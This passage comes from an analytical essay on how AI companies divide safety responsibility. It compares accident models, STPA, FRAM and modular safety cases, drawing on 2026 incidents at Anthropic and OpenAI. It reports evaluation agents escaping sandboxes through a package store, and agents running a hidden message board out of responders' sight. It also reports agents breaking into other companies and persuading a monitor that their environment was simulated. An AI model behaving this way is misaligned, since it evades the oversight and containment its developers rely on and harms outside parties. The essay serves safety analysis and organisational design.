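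Erik Hollnagel's version of the complaint is harder to dismiss, and Hopkins does not address it. Hollnagel sorted accident models into three groups. Simple linear models, such as the domino model, have one chain of events. Complex linear models, among which he included Reason's, have several causes that combine, but influence still runs one way, from the organisation to the accident. In systemic models, causes and effects act on each other.

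Larouzee and Le Coze reply that critics have looked only at the Swiss cheese diagram and ignored Reason's others, including one from 1995 that has two-way arrows for feedback. They also consider the model systemic in a different sense, because it covers the whole organisation up to its senior managers. This is a fair defence of Reason, but a weaker defence of using the familiar picture, because Reason quickly abandoned the 1995 diagram and hardly anyone has seen it.

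The one-way arrow fits AI agents particularly poorly. It shows a hazard travelling in a straight line and either meeting a hole or not, so it cannot represent a repair that changes what the agents do next. For example, when OpenAI's staff rebuilt the package store in July 2026, the company's agents started another message board in a different part of the store.

### What counts as a hole

Other critics, including Dekker, accept that the model covers organisations but find it too vague to use. The diagram doesn't show how causes are linked, and safety managers applying it must decide for themselves what the slices and holes are in a real workplace.

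Reason largely conceded this. In a passage that Larouzee and Le Coze quote, he wrote that no crucial experiment could refute the model and that he had never intended it to be scientific in that way. Larouzee and Le Coze cite Paul Valéry's remark that what is simple is always wrong and anything else is unusable. They argue that the model's vagueness is useful because it lets engineers, managers and regulators discuss the same picture.

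Hopkins offers a firmer rule, which is to count only the causes that somebody could have controlled. Any accident has endless necessary causes, including the fact that the victim came to work that day. The rule is practical after an accident because an investigator can work backwards from the damage.

It runs into difficulty with the departing administrator at the clinic. Hopkins writes that if any one barrier had worked as intended, the accident would not have occurred, but at the clinic they all worked as intended. He also says that major accidents usually happen because barriers that were "supposed to be in place" were not, though nobody had even thought of the barrier that was missing here. One can still call its absence a hole, but then "hole" means the absence of anything that would have helped.

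### Layers that affect each other

Leveson made the criticism that matters most for separate teams, which is that the model assumes independent barriers whose holes line up partly by chance. Dekker similarly warned that people who think of a system as separable parts will check the quality of each part and neglect the whole. This is very close to the worry about separate safety teams in AI companies.

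Hopkins grants in a footnote that barriers are often not fully independent and that the failure of one sometimes makes the rest fail, but he denies that this is the model's fault. He also rejects the view that accidents come from an unlucky alignment of holes. When several barriers are missing at once, he expects an investigator who asks why to find organisational causes, possibly only a few. Larouzee and Le Coze point out that Leveson mistakenly treated a worker's unsafe act as the end of the sequence, whereas Reason's diagram ends with the accident.

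Reason's texts support Hopkins here. Reason warned in 1990 that elaborate defences make a system opaque to the people who run it, so adding a layer can weaken their understanding of the others. He also observed that many accidents begin when operators disable defences for reasons that seem sensible. The test plan at Chernobyl required operators to switch off the emergency cooling system, much as evaluators switch off classifiers before a hacking test.

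The picture, however, shows none of this. Its slices are separate, with nothing joining them, so a reader who has seen only the picture will naturally multiply the miss rates together. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the American health-research agency AHRQ, describes three checks against operating on the wrong side of a patient: following conventions for marking X-rays, signing the correct site when the surgeon first meets the patient, and reviewing the record again in the operating room. In an emergency, hurried staff may get all three wrong or skip them, so a single cause can defeat checks that look independent.

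### Leveson's alternative, step by step

Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and machines that should keep a system within safe limits fail to do so, which is possible even if no part has broken. Her method for finding such problems in advance is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) sets out its four steps. To illustrate them, suppose a company wants to test how well a model can hack.

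The analysts first agree on the losses, meaning the outcomes they consider unacceptable, such as an intrusion into a stranger's computer. They then list the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that an agent in the test can reach machines outside it. The corresponding safety constraint is that the agent must not be able to reach those machines. A further constraint covers what must happen if it can, for example that somebody must find out and end the run before the agent breaks in.

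Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Downward arrows are commands, such as "start the evaluation" or "change the agent's permissions", and upward arrows are feedback, such as alerts and logs. Each controller, whether a person or a machine, has a process model, its current picture of the state of whatever it controls. An on-call engineer who believes a test is sealed will read an alert differently from one who knows it has leaked before.

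**Unsafe control actions.** The analysts take every command in the diagram and consider four ways in which it could be dangerous:

1. Nobody gives the command when the situation requires it.
2. Giving the command creates a danger.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command ends too soon or stays in force too long.

For each dangerous case, analysts work out causal scenarios, which describe how it could come about. The cause may be the controller's decision, the feedback the controller received, the command's route, or the controlled system's response.

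### One command: "stop the evaluation"

Anthropic's and OpenAI's incidents supply examples for all four ways in which this command can be unsafe.

| Way of being unsafe | What it looks like | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Staff trace an alert to a hacking test and let the test run | OpenAI, 27 June |
| Giving it creates a danger | An automatic stop shuts down the target but not the agent, which looks for the target elsewhere | Anthropic's research model |
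| It comes at the wrong time | Staff stop the runs after the agents have broken into another company | OpenAI, 19 July |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Tests resume before anyone has dealt with how the agents were communicating | OpenAI, 7 July |

The last row also carries the opposite danger that the company pauses testing for too long and releases a model without knowing what it can do.

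Carlucci and colleagues analysed a similar command, "kill instance", which ends one running copy of a model. They left the fourth category blank, presumably because killing a program takes no time. That seems right for their command, but somebody has to keep an evaluation stopped, and somebody has to decide when to restart it. The method depends on how the commands are listed, so analysts who write the command as "kill" will probably never ask who may authorise a restart, which turned out to be one of the more important questions at OpenAI.

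We can try the fourth step on the first row of the table, in which nobody stopped the test. Carlucci and colleagues use four questions from John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, and each question leads to a different explanation.

The engineer may have had accurate information but made the wrong decision, for instance by assuming that network scans are normal in a hacking test. In a variant that Carlucci and colleagues call diffusion of responsibility, each controller assumes that another is handling the problem. Alternatively, the feedback may have been missing or late. In May, colleagues had noticed agents reaching the internet, and perhaps nobody told the people on call.

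Even if the engineer did give the order, it might have gone to the wrong copy of the agent, or the software that delivers it might have been broken. The order might also have worked as designed without ending the danger, because the agent had started other programs that kept running or had left stolen passwords where other agents could find them.

These explanations call for different remedies: a clearer rule for deciding, a way to pass on observations, a regular test of the stop command, and cancelling passwords whenever a run ends. Saying that "monitoring had a hole" suggests only more monitoring. The comparison is somewhat biased toward STPA, because its table is easy to fill in once you know what happened.

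### Three methods applied to an AI coding agent

The June 2026 study by Carlucci and colleagues is a fairer test because it appeared before these incidents became public. It examines an AI coding agent working inside an imaginary frontier laboratory, which the researchers built from current law and the published documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They had no access to a real company's operations.

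One of the three methods was STECA, which is related to STPA but meant for systems that exist mainly as plans. The researchers treated safety frameworks, system cards and laws as the plan and extracted 21 control relationships from them. For each relationship, they looked for a controller, a command, the thing being controlled and a source of feedback.

Four of the 21 had no named controller. The documents did not identify who maintains the rules on what the model may access, who assesses catastrophic risk from its internal use, who can pause or restrict it, or who reports incidents to the regulator. A senior safety officer could authorise temporary internal use of a model before a full audit, but nobody had the matching role of withdrawing it. The researchers also noted that nobody was named to receive an offline monitor's findings.

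Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have an owner for each of these jobs and not publish the name. But two months later OpenAI announced that it would establish who can pause work and who can approve a restart, which suggests that at least one company had left at least one of these jobs unassigned.

For the STPA analysis, the researchers drew three controllers: a software engineer, the AI agent, and a single box labelled "Safety and Security Oversight". From seven commands they derived about 250 causal scenarios with a language model's help and grouped them into 35 types. They emphasise delay, where a monitor may detect the danger and a person may make the right decision, but too late to stop the agent from acting.

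The single oversight box is a serious limitation for studying separate teams. It contains both the safety and security staff, so the diagram can't show whether the safety staff pass on information that the security staff need. The researchers deliberately simplified the diagram to keep it readable, but their version of STPA could not have found the kind of gap that OpenAI had. The cruder STECA exercise, which had fifteen controllers, came much closer.

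The third method, FRAM, is Hollnagel's own. Analysts describe the ordinary activities in a system, work out how the output of one feeds into others, and look for ways normal variation could add up to an accident without anything failing. Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities and found four patterns.

The most relevant pattern involves the people who set policy: they write the agent's instructions, configure its sandbox, decide how much code review to require and choose the alert thresholds. They are all under the same pressure to work faster and reduce false alarms, so they loosen each setting a little, for reasons that make sense separately. After some months, all the safeguards are weaker. This pattern describes how one of Reason's latent conditions can develop, and it explains how safeguards that use different technology could still come to miss the same cases.

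In another pattern, a company upgrades its model overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old one. Reviewers can also gradually come to judge the agent's new code by the standard of its earlier code. In the last pattern, a reviewer reads the agent's explanation alongside the code and ends up checking whether the explanation is plausible. Anthropic's offline monitor made a similar mistake when it accepted Mythos 5's statements that its surroundings were simulated.

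The researchers have not observed any of these patterns in a company. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, but they worked from documents about how it is supposed to be done. FRAM also assumes that machines behave consistently and that nobody is trying to defeat the controls. The researchers had to drop the first assumption for an AI agent, and they admit that the second would fail if an agent were evading its monitors. They discarded some early patterns as unrealistic or as ordinary software problems, which is a good sign, and they declined to rank the rest without real data.

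### Finding the missing hand-off before an accident

In 1990, Reason wrote that the terms of his own theory were still "unacceptably vague". He said the theory would fail if investigators could identify latent failures only by looking back from a particular accident.

The Swiss cheese model can do slightly better than that if someone lists the hazards and safeguards and asks which safeguards would stop each hazard. In the clinic's case, this exercise would show, before any records had gone missing, that nothing stops a user who has no right to them. But somebody has to think of the dishonest administrator first, and the exercise doesn't show who should supply the missing check.

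OpenAI's case is different because on 5 July the leaders of the response did not know about the message board, although some employees did. The model's slices represent barriers, and information is not a barrier, so a company could list and examine every slice without noticing that two groups never spoke. For this kind of failure, the model only describes the problem after the accident, when it is easy to call the silence a latent condition.

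Reason's wider theory comes closer. In his 1990 paper, he recommends feedback loops that would tell managers about weaknesses in the workplace and in line management before anyone was hurt, and remarks that companies rarely had them. He later praised organisations that treat a local failure as a sign of a general one. A company that followed this advice in May might have asked where else its agents could leave each other notes. However, Reason did not provide a procedure for working out which team needs to know what.

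System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) explains a failure in which everyone did their own job better than the Swiss cheese model does. To analyse "stop the evaluation", someone must write down who gives the order and what that person has to know. If the researchers and the incident responders have separate boxes in the diagram, a missing arrow between them is visible. STPA can also explain the failure without assuming that anyone was careless. A responder can act sensibly on an outdated belief, and the fault then lies in how the belief gets updated.

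It explains 27 June less well, when the staff on call found the message board themselves, saw that agents were getting into other parts of the network, and still advised letting the run continue. Reason's questions about time pressure and what people had come to regard as normal seem at least as useful there.

STPA also depends on the analyst's imagination. An analyst at OpenAI would probably have drawn the package store as a supplier of software, with no arrow from one agent to another, and so would have missed the message board. The method is laborious, since three controllers produced 250 scenarios and a real company has far more controllers. There is little evidence that it finds more than rival methods do, because Carlucci and colleagues ruled out several older methods on principle and did not run them on the same laboratory.

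A company could still try a small part of it in an afternoon. It could ask everyone who can stop an evaluation what they would need to know before doing so, and who would tell them. It could then ask the people named whether they knew anyone was relying on them.

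## How safety cases handle claims that depend on another team

Engineers in older industries already use safety cases to record what one group needs from another. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the method has spread to cars with machine-learning systems, healthcare, high-rise buildings and now AI.

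Two papers from 2024 shaped the early discussion of safety cases for AI. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and colleagues sorted a developer's possible arguments into four kinds: the model can't cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues explained how a developer might write a safety case and how companies and governments might use it. A case for a single model can depend on several teams, because different staff are likely to hold the evidence for these arguments. For instance, evaluators know what the model can do, while the people who run its sandbox know whether it could escape.

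### The parts of a safety case

A claim is a statement that somebody could check, such as "the clinic's agent sends patient records only to people entitled to them". The argument shows why smaller claims would together establish the main one, for example by considering each way records could leave the clinic. Evidence, such as a test result or an inspection, directly supports the smallest claims.

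Context specifies which agent, database and staff the claim is about. An assumption is something the argument depends on but does not prove. At the clinic, the argument depends on the administrator who asks for records being entitled to them, and nobody has written that assumption down.

According to *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, many existing safety cases leave assumptions implicit and treat the context as common knowledge. When the system changes, engineers have to investigate which parts of the argument still hold.

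### Splitting a case between teams

Kelly (2001), in *Concepts and Principles of Compositional Safety Case Construction*, worked out how to divide a large safety case into modules. Aircraft designers wanted to run many programs on the same computers and be able to rearrange them, but writing a new safety case for every arrangement would have cost too much. With modules, engineers could replace one part of the argument and leave the rest alone. Kelly recommended that the boundaries between modules follow the division of labour and any commercial contracts, so that everyone's responsibilities are clear.

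Each module has an interface that lists the claims the module establishes, its evidence and its context. The interface also lists claims that still need support from elsewhere, and anything the module cites by name from another module. Kelly calls a claim cited this way an "away goal". His diagrams label an away goal with the name of the module that supports it, and put a diamond under any claim that nobody has yet supported.

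To join two modules, engineers match each claim that one module needs with a claim that the other establishes. They also check that the modules' context and evidence don't contradict each other and that every borrowed item exists in the location listed for it. They record the result in a contract that names the modules, the matched claims and the agreed context. If one team later changes its methods but keeps to the contract, the other team doesn't have to redo its work.

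Kelly admits that checking for contradictions is hard to do, although it is easy to describe. He warns about undeclared assumptions with the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which was lost in 1996 after its engineers reused software from an earlier rocket.

He also says that separate arguments for each part won't cover what happens when the parts interact, so somebody has to write a module about the interactions too. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) uses one module for each component and one for each place where the components' guarantees must combine into a guarantee about the whole. In an AI company, the module about interactions seems the most likely to go unwritten, because it belongs to no single team.

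### When two guarantees add up

Kelly compared his interfaces to an older method in which a programmer states what a piece of software relies on and what it guarantees in return. The same logic applies to teams. Team A offers a guarantee, G_A, that holds if its assumption, A_A, is true. Team B does the same:

If A_A, then G_A.

If A_B, then G_B.

Both statements can be correct while both guarantees fail, because neither statement establishes its own assumption. If tests show that A_B is true, then G_B holds. If G_B also implies A_A, then G_A holds too, and both guarantees depend on those tests.

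Suppose the only support for A_A is G_B, and the only support for A_B is G_A. The two statements then reduce to "G_A if G_B" and "G_B if G_A". Both are true if both safeguards work, but also if neither does, so the argument can't be used to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

A simple procedure finds this kind of gap:

1. Mark every assumption that has direct evidence.
2. Mark every guarantee whose assumptions all have marks.
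3. Mark every assumption that a marked guarantee covers.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing new gets a mark.

Anything still unmarked lacks support, either because evidence is missing or because the reasoning goes round in a circle.

The procedure has to follow individual claims because, as Kelly points out, two modules can support each other without circular reasoning. For example, a training team might rely on the tool-call reviewer to block uploads to unknown websites, while the reviewer's team relies on the model to decline to write malware. If each team has tested the claim about its own component, the procedure marks both claims.

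Two safety claims can also soundly depend on each other if the dependence runs forward in time. A monitor may need the permission system to stop agents from switching it off, and the permission system may need the monitor to catch stolen passwords. The argument holds if someone has verified that both are running at the start, and if whether each keeps working depends only on what the other has done so far. Without the initial check, the argument is circular and supports neither claim.

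### Classifiers off because the sandbox is sealed

Suppose evaluators want to switch off a model's classifiers for a hacking test. They guarantee that this will harm no outsider, on the assumption that no agent can reach an outside machine. Before anyone has checked anything, their contract with the team that runs the sandbox might look like this:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim the evaluators need | No agent in the test can reach an outside machine |
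| Claim the sandbox team offers | The sandbox has no direct internet access |
| Agreed context | The test runs on the company's own machines |
| Evidence | None yet |

The offered claim is weaker than the one the evaluators need. OpenAI's sandboxes were also not supposed to have direct internet access, but its agents got out through the package store. The context would be wrong if a supplier hosted the test, as Irregular did for Anthropic. Because the evidence row is empty, neither the assumption nor the evaluators' guarantee gets a mark. Both teams could still be telling the truth, since the evaluators have said only that the test is safe if the sandbox is sealed.

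The average risk per run understates the danger of an unverified seal. Suppose the evaluators are 95% sure the sandbox is sealed, and a model with an open connection does something harmful in 21% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in the British test. The average risk is then about 1% per run, or about ten harmful runs in 1,000. But all the runs share one sandbox, so the evaluators face a 95% chance of no harm from an open connection and a 5% chance of about 200 harmful runs.

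Trying to connect to the internet from inside the sandbox would take little effort and would catch a simple misconfiguration. To catch a route like OpenAI's package store, the team would also have to test the services that agents are allowed to use.

Anthropic had a similar gap in an output safeguard. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company's bioweapon classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate them. About 50,000 people, vetted by outside vendors, had access to these platforms. A setting meant only for internal use had switched the classifiers off. The claim that the classifiers could be off therefore depended on the claim that only Anthropic's own staff used the setting, which was false for eleven months.

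The same setting also kept the traffic from reaching any review system, which removed the evidence most likely to expose the mistake. Anthropic later had a model search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, but Anthropic acknowledged that finding this gap made it more likely that there were others it didn't know about.

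### Two teams that cite each other

Teams can easily write a circular safety case by accident. For example, the clinic's agent might come with two short documents. In one, the training team writes that the model is allowed to go along with doubtful requests for records because the tool-call reviewer blocks improper exports. In the other, the reviewer's team writes that the reviewer is allowed to approve any export the user asked for because the model declines improper requests.

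Each document cites a safeguard that exists, so both would pass a quick check of the references, but they would fail the marking procedure because neither team has offered any evidence. Worse, each team has used the other's safeguard as a reason to weaken its own. If both act on their documents, both assumptions become false and the departing administrator gets the records.

One team can end the circular dependence by testing its safeguard on its own. The reviewer's team could give the reviewer 100 improper exports, as though the model had already agreed to them. If the reviewer blocked 90, the training team could rely on that figure, and somebody would have to decide whether the other ten were acceptable. If the reviewer blocked hardly any because it had no list of who may see which records, the contract would at least show that neither team could support the claim without the clinic's help.

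### What three companies publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish safety arguments, though only Google DeepMind regularly calls them safety cases. Since February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has required Risk Reports, which assess how its models' capabilities, the threats they might pose and the company's safeguards fit together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels, High and Critical, and specifies when a model at each level needs safeguards. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews internal Safeguards Reports and recommends safeguards.

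Google DeepMind (2025) defined a safety case in February 2025 as an assessable argument that the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities are acceptably low. A governance body must approve the case before general release. The current version of the policy behind these reviews is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
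| Covers outputs and actions together | Yes for misaligned models; the weapons arguments centre on misuse and theft | Yes for GPT-6 Astra | Covers both misuse and misalignment |
| Names an owner for each assumption | Apparently not | Apparently not; an advisory group oversees safeguards | Apparently not; a governance body approves the case |
| Covers internal testing | Covers internal models, but missed the feedback platforms in February | Requires safeguards during development only at Critical | Covers large internal deployments at certain research capabilities |
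| What ends or reopens the argument | The next scheduled report, or an update between reports | A higher capability level; dated changes to system cards | Review continues after release |

Anthropic's argument about misaligned models comes closest to a modular case. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) goes through the August report claim by claim. The report divides the risk by type of misalignment and breaks each part down into three factors:

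risk = (probability of the misalignment) × (expected harm if it occurs) × (share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent)

The first two factors depend mostly on how the model behaves, and the third on monitoring and other action safeguards. Anthropic also says that if an early claim failed and models turned out to be good at hiding what they do, many of the later claims would fail too. A safety case should make this kind of dependency visible.

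Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic relies too heavily on its monitoring to catch serious trouble, since nobody noticed the intrusions in its hacking tests until the company searched old transcripts. The objection is strong because the claim that monitoring would reveal harmful behaviour depends on another part of the argument, the list of systems that the monitors cover. Since the incidents, Anthropic has extended its offline monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

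The report also leaves out much of what can go wrong with an agent. According to Mowshowitz, its argument about misalignment excludes honest mistakes and sloppy code, and cyberattacks are not among its core threats. It therefore doesn't cover an agent that mistakenly emails a clinic's records to the wrong person or deletes a customer's database. Anthropic deliberately limits these reports to catastrophic risks, so they aren't safety cases for ordinary products.

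OpenAI treated the two kinds of safety together when it released GPT-6 Astra, the first model it has designated as Critical. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* reports that Astra, when working as an agent, handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. None of this shows whether one team's claims depend on another's.

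All three companies say who reviews or approves safeguards, but approving a safeguard is different from owning a claim about it. The owner of the claim "the sandbox is sealed" would have to know whether it is currently true and tell the evaluators if that changed. Carlucci and colleagues found that published frameworks leave several such roles without a named holder. Companies may keep better lists internally. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the framework's new governance section thin and says it still depends on internal judgement.

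Safety frameworks cover internal testing unevenly. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models designated as Critical. Astra was the first model to receive that designation, so the models that attacked Hugging Face in July had not triggered the requirement. Google DeepMind (2025) extended its safety case reviews that September to large internal deployments of models with advanced abilities in machine-learning research. A short hacking test might not count as a large deployment, even if it carried more risk than one.

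Anthropic's August report covers "Model 2", an internal model that the company doesn't plan to release. Its February report, however, "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", in words quoted by The Next Web. Anthropic has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from "very low" to "low". A safety argument can look complete for months even when it has accidentally left out a place where people use the model.

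### What should end an argument's validity

A safety case describes a system at one time, so it needs a way to expire. An earlier pilot report by Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August that year and stated which later models its conclusions would cover. The company now schedules Risk Reports every three to six months, and in May 2026 it refined its policy on updates about individual models between reports.

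Even frequent reports can miss changes that affect some of their assumptions. The August report covered events up to 15 July, about two weeks before Anthropic disclosed the intrusions from its hacking tests. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company did cite recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its own arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it was less certain. Raising the rating was sensible, but it didn't identify which claim in the argument the incidents had weakened.

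A new product can also invalidate an assumption without any change to the model. On 29 September, OpenAI (2026) added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. If the original argument had assumed that a person starts each task and is there to answer the reviewer's questions, that assumption would be doubtful for dots, even if the model's test scores stayed the same.

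*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) proposes a more precise method for agents that make commitments to one another. Its illustrative safety case links each assumption to the conditions that support it and to the people responsible. If a payment provider changes its access policy, for example, engineers can trace which contracts depended on the old one. If a similar record existed for a sandbox, opening the sandbox to the internet would immediately remove support for the claim "the classifiers may be off", regardless of when the next report was due.

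### The Nimrod and the problem of paperwork

A British inquiry into a fatal air accident found that good records help only if people read them. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the accident.

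The aircraft had a safety case, which three organisations had worked on. According to the Review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the manufacturer BAE Systems carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the hazard from the pipe that caused the fire. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was finished.

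The Ministry of Defence's project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed it off without reading any of them. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "Tolerable". Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

In Kelly's diagrams, a diamond under a claim means that it still needs support, and the claim about the hot pipe would have had one. The ministry and QinetiQ both treated someone else's work as evidence that the support existed. A contract listing the unsupported claims might have helped, but BAE's reports already contained that information, and people could just as easily have signed a contract without reading it.

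In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) blamed a wider culture of "paper safety". Military safety cases were long and obscure, and often came from consultants who might never have visited the aircraft. Few people at the Nimrod's home base knew that its safety case existed. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process, but seldom whether the argument was any good. He also warned about Kelly's type of diagram, because he had seen examples that were yards long and gave people false comfort.

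Defenders of safety cases reply that this was bad practice and that the method is sound. Haddon-Cave largely agreed. He called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly, and recommended keeping them but renaming them "risk cases". He wanted the military to write them in-house, keep them short, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. Kelly had published a list of mistakes to avoid, including treating the document as the goal and leaving it unused.

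The reply is only partly convincing. Haddon-Cave noted that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash had already heard most of the same complaints about railway safety cases. Its first report came out in 2001, the year work on the Nimrod's safety case began. If organisations keep misusing a method in the same way, a better template probably won't stop them.

Anthropic follows some of Haddon-Cave's advice by writing its Risk Reports itself and admitting mistakes in them. But the August report is 186 pages long. An evaluator about to switch off a classifier needs a current answer to one question and is unlikely to look for it there.

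### Confirmation bias

Leveson, the safety engineer who criticised the Swiss cheese model, has a more basic objection. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists this confirmation bias among the problems she identifies. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) discusses how regulators judge whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. Her own method, STPA, starts instead with the ways a system could cause a loss.

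*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of confirmation bias. Leveson has also suggested that regulators who read such a case may adopt its authors' way of thinking when they should be challenging it.

Peter Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, challenged this on an engineers' mailing list. He asked why, if confirmation bias was such a big problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs didn't suffer badly from it too (Ladkin, 2014). Another message, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, points out that some companies present the same case for the same equipment in civil aerospace and under a safety-case regime. Its author had noticed no systematic bias among the assessors.

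These replies show that Leveson's argument needs a comparison, because a regulator would want evidence that another method's users find more hazards before preferring it. But the replies don't show that bias is absent. We would expect two systems to produce similar decisions if both were sound or if both were biased in the same way, and an engineer's good impression of colleagues isn't enough to determine which is true.

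Dependence between teams probably makes the bias worse. Evaluators who want their classifiers off have a reason to believe the sandbox is sealed, the sandbox team has a reason to say it is, and neither benefits from finding a leak. Kelly recommended that a safety case have both an author and someone with the skill to attack its assumptions, and thought the second person was too often missing. He and John McDermid also advised arguing that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe, which at least requires the author to list the risks.

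Anthropic has tried several ways of having its Risk Reports challenged. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and published two versions of its review, the second written in anticipation of changes to Anthropic's text. Outside criticism can therefore affect the argument itself. Anthropic (2026) says that a policy change in April lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's board, request an outside review of any Risk Report. The Trust did not request one for the August report.

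For that report, Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The model began its review by acknowledging the conflict in having a Claude model assess a report about Claude models. After 24 minutes, it judged the report largely faithful but one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It also noted that a system for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly. Anthropic published the criticisms, called them fair, and said these two would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

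## Ways of organising responsibility for outputs and actions

Human reviewers' power to delay a launch or end a test depends partly on how a company divides its safety work. They can end up in the same position as the model that reviewed Anthropic's August report, which could criticise the report but not delay it.

A company has roughly four choices. It can make one team responsible for both outputs and actions, keep separate teams under one accountable head, place safety staff inside its product and research teams, or keep separate teams and have an independent reviewer check their work. Companies mix these. The entries below are based on reasoning about incentives, because nobody seems to have compared the four inside AI companies.

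| Arrangement | Who can stop work | Who tests the whole path from request to action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One team for both | The team's lead, if the company lets that person hold a launch | The team itself | Independence, since people test what they built; expertise, since few people know both model training and network security |
| Separate teams, one head | The head | Nobody, unless the head assigns the job | Speed, since disagreements wait for the head |
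| Safety staff inside product and research teams | Usually the product or research manager | Each team, for its own product | Independence, since the manager with the deadline directs the safety staff |
| Separate teams and an independent reviewer | The reviewer, if it has a veto; otherwise whoever receives its advice | The reviewer, if it has the access and the skill | Speed, and the price of a second set of experts |

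At the clinic, a single team would have a good chance of finding the problem with the export, because the same people would see the text classifier pass the sentence and the sandbox pass the email. But if they had assumed while building the system that administrators are honest, they would probably assume it again while testing. Safety staff inside a healthcare product team might know that hospital employees sometimes look up records they have no legitimate reason to read, but they would have to ask their own manager to delay the product. An outside reviewer could ask for the delay more easily but would need time to learn how clinics work.

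### OpenAI merges safety with research

OpenAI moved towards the third arrangement in July 2026, while keeping a head of safety. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, relays a Wired report of 10 July that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, had told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was VP of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

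OpenAI said Glaese would bring safety work further into the research teams. It argued that people need to understand what a model can do to make good safety decisions, and the possible effects on safety to make good research decisions. The events of May support this, because someone who understood both training and network security would have been more likely to recognise the danger of the message board.

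Wired reported the merger only on 10 July, so it probably can't explain why staff missed the warnings in May and June. OpenAI's agents began their attack on Hugging Face the next day, too soon for the merger to get much credit or blame for what followed.

### Whether OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team

The more disputed change came at the end of July. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Senior staff in existing teams reportedly took over the work by subject, with separate owners for biological risk and cyber risk. Apparently nobody lost their job. OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a stock-market listing.

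OpenAI denied the central claim on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web, which had published Constantin's article, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial. Constantin also admitted that The Next Web should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

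Both accounts accept that senior people inside existing teams now have responsibility for particular subjects, as the update to Constantin's article points out. They disagree about whether those people still form a team, which depends partly on what the word means. It would be more useful to know whether they examine the same evidence together, and whether any of them has the job of looking for risks that fit none of the subjects, but neither account settles this. According to the original article, no single team had the whole picture any more. OpenAI's reply identifies Jain as the person who should have it, but she can know only what her research leaders and their staff pass on.

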